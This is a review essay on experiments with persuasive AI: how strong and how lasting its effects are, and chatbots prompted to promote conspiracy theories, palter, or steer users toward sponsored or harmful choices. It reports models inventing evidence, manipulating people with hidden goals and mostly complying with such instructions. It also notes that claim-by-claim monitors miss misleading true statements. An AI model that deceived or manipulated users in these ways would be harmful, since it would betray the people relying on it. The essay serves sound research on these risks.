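The restriction also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the slowed models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Both ratings fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

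Because the researchers assigned participants at random to slowed or unrestricted models, the restriction must have caused the drop in persuasion. People stayed for about as many turns with both, so conversation length does not explain the drop. The models' advantage over expert humans therefore depends on writing a lot very quickly.

It is less certain that the number of claims is what persuades people. Shorter messages also have less room for explanation, the long waits may have changed how people read them, and the slowed models seemed more human. A cleaner test would let the models write at full length and speed but vary how many factual claims they make.

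Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of humans and models. But the tie between the slowed models and the coached debaters does not fit this pattern well. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they then made fewer than five. The slowed models made about 12 but were no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or made better use of each one.

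Other evidence from the contest suggests that people have more than one way to persuade. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were as persuasive as those that relied on facts.

There are also several possible reasons why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims. This last explanation would be less reassuring, because weak claims could then work nearly as well as strong ones. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

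### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants to rate the same policy statements again. Most of the 2,782 people who did so had had their conversations about ten months earlier, but some had had them only five months earlier.

In the conversations with follow-up data, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining human effect could easily have been zero. The models' remaining effect was statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so it may have been very small. The models' lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points.

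The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. But people who had talked to models were about as likely to return as people who had talked to humans, so dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

About a seventh of the models' immediate effect remained, at least as large a share as for the human persuaders. There was reason to expect the models' effect to fade faster, because long, rapid replies leave people little time to think of objections, and earlier psychological research found that attitudes formed with less thought tend to be less durable.

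Most persuasion fades. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short partisan article or video clip could last up to a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations with AI meant to reduce hostility between American parties, and most of their effects had disappeared by the long-term follow-up.

The table compares how much of the immediate effect remained in several experiments with conversational AI.

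| Subject of the conversation | Time to follow-up | Share of immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Candidates in the 2024 US election | 1 month | About a third |
| Policies for undocumented immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| British policy issues, several models (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
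| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5 weeks | 49% or 80%, depending on the calculation |
| Any conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 2 months | No detectable fading |

The political effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. After ten months, 14% of the effect remained, whereas only about 0.01% would have remained if 40% had survived each month. However, the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants.

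In the immigration experiment, the chatbot's effect lasted about as well as the teacher video's. Five weeks later, 56% of the video's effect remained, and almost the same share of the chatbot's.

### Why does debunking seem to last longer?

Some of the difference comes from when and how the researchers measured the effects. The debunking experiments followed people for two months at most, so nobody knows whether their effects would last ten months. But the effect in the conspiracy study had not detectably faded after two months, while the political effects in the table had shrunk by about half or more after one month, so follow-up time cannot explain the whole difference.

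How the figures are calculated also matters. For the antisemitic theories, the lower of the two figures, 49%, is adjusted for the drift in the control group's belief and is well within the range of the political results.

The most favourable evidence that debunking has a lasting effect comes from a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, to which *Science* later attached an expression of concern. They still report in their corrected data archive that the effect remained after two months, but the apparent advantage of debunking depends heavily on this one experiment.

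If the difference is real, the design of the conversations may help explain it. In the debunking experiments, participants chose a theory they already believed and gave their own reasons for believing it, which the model could then rebut. Someone who learns why a photograph from the Moon looks odd may never again find it suspicious. In the political experiments, participants had less reason to remember the conversation, because they discussed a statement the researchers had assigned, which some may hardly have thought about before.

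The topics also differ in what people hear afterwards. Someone who changes their mind about rent controls will soon hear good arguments for their old view, while someone who stops believing the Moon landings were staged is less likely to come across new evidence for the theory, unless they return to the websites or friends that first convinced them. This could make debunking more durable in general but less durable for committed members of conspiracy groups.

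These explanations are plausible but untested. A fair comparison would use the same model to discuss both conspiracy theories and policies with similar people, let them choose the subject in both cases, and follow them for the same length of time.

### Getting people to listen

The contest tested typed conversations between strangers. A canvasser might do better face to face, where people can hear tone and see expressions, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. Friends, doctors and others the listener already trusts may also be more persuasive than a debater hired for an experiment.

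The participants were also paid volunteers, and a campaign would rarely get 14 minutes of someone's attention so easily. This matters because the total effect of a persuasive message depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it moves each of them:

total change = number of people reached × average change per person

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is, because reach varies more. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In the contest, the models were about one and a half times as persuasive as the elite debaters, so a rival could make up the difference by reaching about 50% more people.

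Typed conversations with human experts are hard to offer at scale because each one takes an expert's time. A model removes that limit, but people still have to want to talk to it. Chen and colleagues tested whether they would by advertising a persuasive chatbot on Meta's platforms. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 to talk to it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

They then estimated the cost of winning a vote. Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how they recruited participants. If one conversation in 20 won a vote, as the lasting effect in their experiment suggested, each vote would cost between $48 and $74. They estimated that winning a vote through video advertisements would cost $100.

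That comparison greatly favours the chatbot, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in real life and the advertisement only 1%. Twelve experts gave a median estimate of 14% for the advertisement. Using that figure, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade its users without recruiting anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company might achieve. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an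 ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

| Type of persuasion | Effect on attitudes | Change in hypothetical votes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point, possibly chance |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments had few opportunities to persuade anyone. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged them to discuss the economy. Even so, universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants who were meant to receive the arguments never did.

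Low exposure was one problem, but even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about the policy when it slipped the subject into another discussion, and 212 in the open conversation. A campaign therefore needs to hold people's attention as well as reach them.

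Repeating the message did not clearly increase its effect. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. The effect looked larger among people who had given the chatbot such an opportunity in the day before the final survey. That comparison was not randomised, but it fits the evidence that persuasion fades quickly.

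Velez and colleagues tested only one policy and gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions. A company that had its chatbot argue more forcefully could have a larger effect, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Chatbots have the best opportunities to persuade people about politics when people raise the subject themselves, which they seldom do for now. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If more people start asking chatbots how to vote, the effects measured in survey experiments will become a better guide to the effects outside them.

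## Can the same method make people believe conspiracy theories?

Changing a debunking chatbot's instructions is enough to make it argue for a conspiracy theory, which researchers call bunking. If people judge evidence well, bunking should be harder than debunking, because most conspiracy theories are false and there is more good evidence against them than for them. But a model can invent evidence, and if people can't tell, it may persuade them of something false as easily as something true.

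Costello and colleagues compared the two in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The team includes the three researchers who ran the 2024 debunking study, along with staff of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation.

### Why the participants were undecided

The 2024 study recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory. They are little use for testing whether the same method can raise belief, since someone who rates a theory at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. Researchers could try to lower belief among believers and raise it among sceptics, but the two groups differ in many other ways, which could explain any difference in the results.

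Costello and colleagues therefore asked each participant for a theory they were unsure about, along with their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model checked that the answer expressed real uncertainty, and anyone whose answer failed could try once more. Participants then rated the theory on the same 0–100 scale as in the 2024 study, and the researchers analyzed only those who rated it between 25 and 75. A computer randomly assigned half of them to bunking and half to debunking. Each participant could send the model up to ten messages, or stop after two.

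With this design, both groups had room to move in either direction, and they differed only in the side the model argued.

However, participants picked theories that they already found half credible, so the results don't show whether a model can convince someone who finds a theory absurd, or strengthen a firm believer's conviction. Persuading a random person of a random theory would probably be harder.

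The experiments had no control group that chatted about something else, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. The lack of a control group makes it harder to compare the sizes of the two effects, though it doesn't affect the gap between people who heard one side and people who heard the other. If belief would have drifted down by one point without any persuasion, the true effect of bunking is a point larger than the measured one, and the true effect of debunking is a point smaller. A difference of a point or two between the two effects is therefore weak evidence that one side is more persuasive.

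The researchers also used an AI system with web search to check whether the participants' theories were true. It rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something untrue.

### Two models that were free to lie

The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Its instructions specified which side to take and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Average belief started at 55. Bunking raised it by 13.6 points (confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1), and debunking lowered it by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1).

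The effects also spread to conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered. Belief in those rose after bunking and fell after debunking.

The second experiment, with 814 participants, used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place. An automated judge found that it still tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of the bunking conversations, the same share as the model without safeguards. Belief rose by 11.9 points under bunking and fell by 12.9 points under debunking.

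The instructions presented the conversation as part of a research study on persuasion, which may have made the model more likely to comply. But anyone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could describe their request the same way.

The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment, but this does not prove that they were equal. The confidence intervals are consistent with bunking being up to 4.0 points stronger than debunking in the first experiment, or up to 3.6 points weaker in the second. They do rule out debunking changing beliefs much more than bunking on average, at least when people are undecided and the model is allowed to lie.

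The debunking results also give new evidence on the method of the 2024 study, whose data problems Phelan described. Belief fell by 12.1 and 12.9 points, close to the 12.3-point fall in the 2024 study's second experiment. But this is not an independent replication, because much of the team is the same and the participants were undecided rather than believers.

### A participant who was unsure about chemtrails

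According to one conspiracy theory, the white trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails", chemicals that governments spray on the population in secret. A participant in the second experiment was unsure whether "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior" and put their confidence at 49 out of 100.

GPT-4o endorsed the theory and invented evidence for it. The participant first remarked that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour, and soon wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". Their confidence after the conversation was 99.

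In a second conversation, another instance of GPT-4o corrected the false claims from the first. It explained, among other things, that the trails are contrails, which form when water vapour from the engines condenses and freezes. The participant's final rating was 10.

Few people changed their minds this much. The participant's belief rose by 50 points, about four times the average for that experiment, then fell to 39 points below where it started. The average participant ended about 3 points below their starting level. The case is best read as showing how far one conversation can move an individual.

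### How well did the corrections work?

Everyone in the bunking groups received a correction. After the main questions, the researchers told them that the AI might have misled them and checked that they had understood. The model that wrote the correction could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and its first message had to address every false claim.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues conclude that beliefs created by bunking can be reversed.

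This is encouraging, but the correction was made under very favorable conditions. It came minutes after the falsehoods, from a model with a full transcript, to people who had just learned from the researchers that the AI had misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will usually get none of this. The final rating is also unusually open to the experimenter demand effect, because participants had just answered questions confirming that some of what they had heard was false, and few would then want to say they still believed it.

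A return to the starting level is also a lenient test of whether the correction undid the bunking. The correction was similar to a debunking conversation, and debunking alone lowered belief by 12.1 and 12.9 points in similar people. Those who heard the falsehoods first and then the correction ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they started. The comparison is rough because the correcting model had a somewhat different task, but it suggests that some of the bunking's effect remained.

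The corrections also matter for the ethics of the research, because the researchers deliberately made people more confident in theories that were almost all false and explained this only afterwards. University ethics boards approved the work, and participants had agreed to take part in a study. The researchers could hardly have measured the danger without really trying to mislead people, and on average participants ended with more accurate beliefs about their theory than they started with.

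The experiments may still have done harm. A participant who closed the survey between the two conversations would have missed the correction. Average belief ended below its starting level, but some participants may have ended above theirs. Bunking had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories, and the final rating covered only the participant's own theory, so it cannot show whether the correction undid that change. The defence of the experiments depends heavily on the correction lasting, and a rating taken immediately afterwards is weak evidence that it does.

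### Telling the model to be truthful

The third experiment, with 818 participants, used the standard GPT-4o again but added an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even when arguing for a conspiracy that had never happened. The instruction applied to both bunking and debunking.

The researchers checked whether the model followed instructions by having an AI system with web search score the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

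| | Safeguards removed, free to lie | Standard model, free to lie | Standard model, truth constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief from bunking | 13.6 points | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief from debunking | 12.1 points | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when bunking | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The constraint cut the effect of bunking by roughly two thirds and made no significant difference to debunking. A conversation contained about 12 checkable claims relevant to the participant's theory. A typical bunking conversation with the standard model therefore included about three false claims without the constraint and fewer than one with it.

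A single instruction removed about three quarters of the falsehoods, so the model could already identify most of these claims well enough to avoid them. By the standards we apply to people, the earlier conversations were closer to lying than to honest mistakes.

The constraint weakened bunking because the model did not really argue for the theory in some conversations and argued less persuasively in the rest.

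An earlier version of the paper, which covered only these three experiments, contains enough figures to separate the two. It puts the average rise under the constraint at 4.8 points, slightly higher than the later version. The model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations, compared with under 1% of the debunking ones. When the researchers read these 60 or so conversations, they found that the model had often opened in favour of the theory and then turned against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief in them fell by 14.4 points. If b is the average rise in the other 85%, then

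0.85 × b − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.8,

which makes b about 8 points. Without the constraint, the rise was 11.9 points. So of the roughly 7 points that bunking lost, about half came from weaker arguments and about half from conversations in which the model changed sides.

The earlier version reports that the constraint reduced the effect by 67% in conversations where the model did argue for the theory, but its other figures fit only if about 67% of the effect remained. By those figures, a model that sticks to the truth and keeps to its task still promotes conspiracy theories fairly effectively.

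The theories the model abandoned may also have been the least defensible, leaving ones that were easier to argue for than average. The researchers therefore compared debunking with bunking using only theories the model was willing to argue both for and against. On these theories, debunking was 3.2 points stronger (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), a modest and uncertain advantage for the truth.

### Misleading with true statements

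A model that is forbidden to lie can still palter, which means misleading people with true statements. To make chemtrails sound plausible, for example, it could write that the US Army sprayed test particles over American cities during the Cold War, and that governments have paid for aircraft to seed clouds. Both statements are accurate, but they mislead readers if the model leaves out that neither has anything to do with the trails behind airliners.

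Costello and colleagues think the truth-constrained model kept some of its power to persuade by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. Believers in conspiracy theories often argue in the same way.

The models relied mostly on accurate claims even when they were free to lie. In the earlier version of the paper, belief still rose in the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy in each experiment. The increase was 13.4 points with the safeguards removed, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 under the truth constraint.

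Checking claims one at a time will therefore miss much of the problem. A fact-checker who examines each sentence of a paltering conversation finds nothing to correct, and automated monitors that work the same way will miss the deception too.

The experiments on British political issues left open whether false claims add to persuasion, because the versions with more false claims also had more claims of every kind. Here, bunking became clearly weaker when the researchers added the constraint, although the number of relevant claims barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0 per conversation across both sides. This is some of the better evidence that making false claims helps a persuader whose case is poor.

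This evidence is not conclusive. The researchers recruited participants for each experiment separately, and an instruction to be truthful may also have made the model more cautious in tone. The most truthful conversations were also not a random sample, because some theories have more true material in their favour than others, and a model arguing for one of those can be both accurate and convincing.

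### Do newer models refuse?

The fourth experiment, with the remaining 1,272 participants, tested four models newer than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. They were Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. All had their usual safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to lie.

Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for the conspiracy theories when told to, and raised participants' belief in them. Claude complied in 97% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 almost never promoted a theory and mostly argued against it, despite its instructions.

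OpenAI's models therefore went from nearly complete compliance to nearly complete refusal. A company can evidently build a capable model that refuses such requests, so the other three's ability to argue did not make their compliance unavoidable. The experiment does not show what OpenAI changed, or whether more determined efforts to get round the refusal would succeed.

Models' willingness to persuade also depends on the subject. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to promote things such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even when no one tried to bypass its safeguards. Several of the same researchers worked on both projects.

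Gemini and GPT behaved consistently across the two sets of tests, but Claude refused to promote extremism while arguing for conspiracy theories nearly every time. Anthropic may treat conspiracy theories as a matter for debate and extremism as a danger when it trains Claude. Some conspiracy theories are dangerous too, such as those about Jews or vaccines. A model's refusal to engage in one kind of harmful persuasion is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will refuse another.

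A model that argued against every conspiracy theory would mislead people about the true ones, and about 2% of the participants' theories were rated true. A truth constraint avoids this problem in principle, because it lets the model support a theory when the evidence does.

Chatbots may debunk falsehoods when they are not instructed to promote them. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The testers asked popular chatbots and search engines about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

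Those chatbots had not been told to mislead people, but the models in the conspiracy experiments had, and most complied. For now, the greater risk seems to come from whoever writes a chatbot's instructions, which its users normally cannot see.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth in the average change of belief, but this applies to models that are free to lie. The standard model was about as persuasive on both sides, though 22.8% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. When the truth constraint brought the two sides to nearly the same accuracy, debunking was 6.4 points stronger. Good evidence therefore helps to persuade people, but false claims can make up for its absence.

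Debunking also produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking conversation moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the bunking one. Bunking more often produced small shifts, with many people coming to think their theory might have some truth to it. Debunking led a smaller number to give theirs up almost entirely.

Part of this difference may come from the limits of the 0-to-100 scale. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40. The average starting rating was 55, so more people lacked room for a 40-point rise than for a 40-point fall. If the ratings followed a bell curve with the spread that the reported effect sizes imply, about a third of participants could not have risen that far and about a tenth could not have fallen that far. Among people with enough room, the shares who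 moved 40 points would be roughly 18% for debunking and 10% for bunking, so debunking would keep a smaller advantage. The researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, so it needs to be tested with new data.

Participants' opinions of the AI pointed the other way. The table gives the average ratings from the first experiment.

| Participants' rating of the AI | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
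| Gave new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and appeared again in the second experiment. One sentence in the paper states that the debunking AI had the advantage in the combined data, but this is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with these figures and with the paper's abstract.

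Costello and colleagues offer two explanations for the ratings. Arguments for a conspiracy theory may feel more informative because they are more surprising. Participants also already found their theories partly credible, so the AI was agreeing with them when bunking and telling them they were wrong when debunking. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking, although in the second experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

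The last row of the table is the most worrying. People rated a model instructed to mislead them as no more biased than one arguing for the truth. If they cannot tell the difference, they cannot choose the more honest chatbot, and a company that wanted satisfied users would have no commercial reason to prefer it.

The conversation itself may make people less suspicious. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots that gave misinformation. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when it was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that when a chatbot answers people's exact question, the answer seems tailored to their needs. That would help bunking and debunking equally, which fits the similar ratings for bias.

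In all three experiments with GPT-4o, the more inclined participants were to believe conspiracy theories in general, the less debunking changed their beliefs relative to bunking. Bunking may well persuade these people more than debunking does, even when it has no advantage on average. Trust in AI made no consistent difference to which was more persuasive.

The truth had its clearest advantage in the mock social media posts that Costello and colleagues asked participants to write about their theory. Debunking had a large beneficial effect on the posts, while bunking hardly changed them. The people whom a model had talked into a conspiracy theory were apparently not eager to spread it.

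Reputation is one possible reason. The researchers cite earlier work which found that sharing fake news damages a person's standing with others. Someone whose belief in a theory has risen from 55 to 69 may still not want to defend it in front of friends, while a post that doubts the theory carries less risk. Posting would also take a larger change of mind than moving a slider.

If real posts follow the same pattern, bunking would mostly affect only the people who talked to the chatbot, while debunking would also reach others. That would limit the damage from a misleading chatbot with few users, but one with millions could spread a conspiracy theory widely even if none of them shared it.

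## Can a model steer people into wrong answers and bad choices without their noticing?

Participants in the conspiracy experiments had no quick way to find out who was right. Quiz questions have known answers, and some purchases are plainly worse than others, so researchers can count how often a model steers people to a wrong answer or a bad purchase and then ask whether they noticed.

### Wrong answers in a paid quiz

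In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. A fifth of the quiz-takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they argued for.

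For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

| Source of advice | Correct answers when the advice was right | Correct answers when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
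| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz-takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human did. People working alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong, so persuasion accounts for only part of these figures. Claude's misleading advice lowered quiz-takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and the humans' advice lowered it by about 8.

A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Misleading advice cut participants' accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%, and honest advice raised it to 83.6%. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so its comparisons with people are weaker.

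### Explanations for false headlines

An older experiment shows how much more convincing an AI's verdict is with an explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labeled each one true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

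Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline and rates it 2 can move only one point if the AI correctly calls it false, but three points if the AI calls it true. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and they selected the explanations for quality, so it is weak evidence that lies are naturally more convincing than the truth.

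### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, one harmful option looked like a scam, one was over budget, and one was cheap at first but came with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

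GPT-4o was given one of three sets of instructions. In the neutral version, it was told to help the user. In the manipulative version, it was told it would score 100 points for steering the user towards one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third version had the same aim and added a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the financial situations, people shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of techniques made no detectable difference to these rates, so a hidden aim was enough without it.

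The choices were hypothetical and nobody could lose money. People may think harder about a scam when it threatens their own savings.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of the same idea with Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into a risky fund. They also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, in one condition, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other. The control group read information cards that favoured one side.

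The table covers participants who initially leaned away from the side that the model or the cards favoured. It shows the percentage who switched to that side, calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

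The paper reports the investment result as an odds ratio of 3.44, but people were only a little under twice as likely to switch (65% versus 35%). The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds, which are the number who switched divided by the number who didn't.

Telling the model to manipulate people clearly changed how many of them switched only for the health supplements. In the policy conversations, the instruction raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not detectably change how many people switched. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

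The experiment shows that a model with an undisclosed goal can change a person's financial decision without obvious manipulation. It does not show that people ended up with bad investments, because the model argued for the steady fund as well as the risky one, and either could suit someone.

### Sponsored books

A company that earns commission on certain products has an obvious reason to give its chatbot a hidden goal. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so on average these were no better or worse than the others.

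Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of a participant's guesses that were correct, with anyone who reported no bias scored as zero.

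| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

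About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Using a chatbot instead of a search page made little difference unless the model had instructions to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade reported any bias, although most of those who did could identify the books it had promoted.

The models rarely invented facts. They wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each alternative, and often added caveats to the alternatives or described them blandly. Disparaging or neglecting the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored book did, though the researchers did not assign these tactics at random.

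Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people still chose the dollar, so they evidently did not care much about any of the books. Weak preferences are easy to change, and the result may not apply to choices people care more about, such as a pension or a car.

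When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. Some people therefore minded being steered once they knew.

### What a correlation of 0.05 means

Sponsorship is hard to spot if nobody mentions it, and false statements may be too. In their contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

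A correlation of 0 would mean that the two measures had no straight-line relationship at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for:

0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The remaining 99.75% of the variation in people's suspicion was unrelated to how inaccurate the claims were. If we picked two conversations at random and guessed that the listener who heard the larger share of false claims felt more lied to, we would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

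Listeners may still have been quite suspicious, but no more so of the inaccurate persuaders than of the accurate ones. The correlation may also be weak partly because of the measures. An automated system checked the claims and will have made mistakes, which pushes a correlation towards zero. The question also mentioned lying, and a listener who spots an error may think it was an honest mistake.

Other results from the contest suggest that measurement problems are not the whole explanation. People who heard a larger number of inaccurate claims felt they had learned more, as did people who heard a larger number of accurate ones. Both kinds of claim were also about equally associated with attitude change. If listeners had been filtering out the errors, accurate claims should have had a clear advantage.

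People were also poor judges of a model's motives. The chatbot in Akbulut and colleagues' investment experiment had a hidden goal, but when participants rated from 1 to 5 whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, the average was 3.8. Over three quarters of the people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistants described them as helpful. Some mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, including 29% of those who discussed purchases with the version that had a list of techniques, and more might have if the researchers had asked directly.

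A confident tone is also an unreliable warning sign. In the quiz, Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, which seemed to explain part of its advantage. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the models used fewer such words than the humans and were still more persuasive.

### Chatty answers and a button to check them

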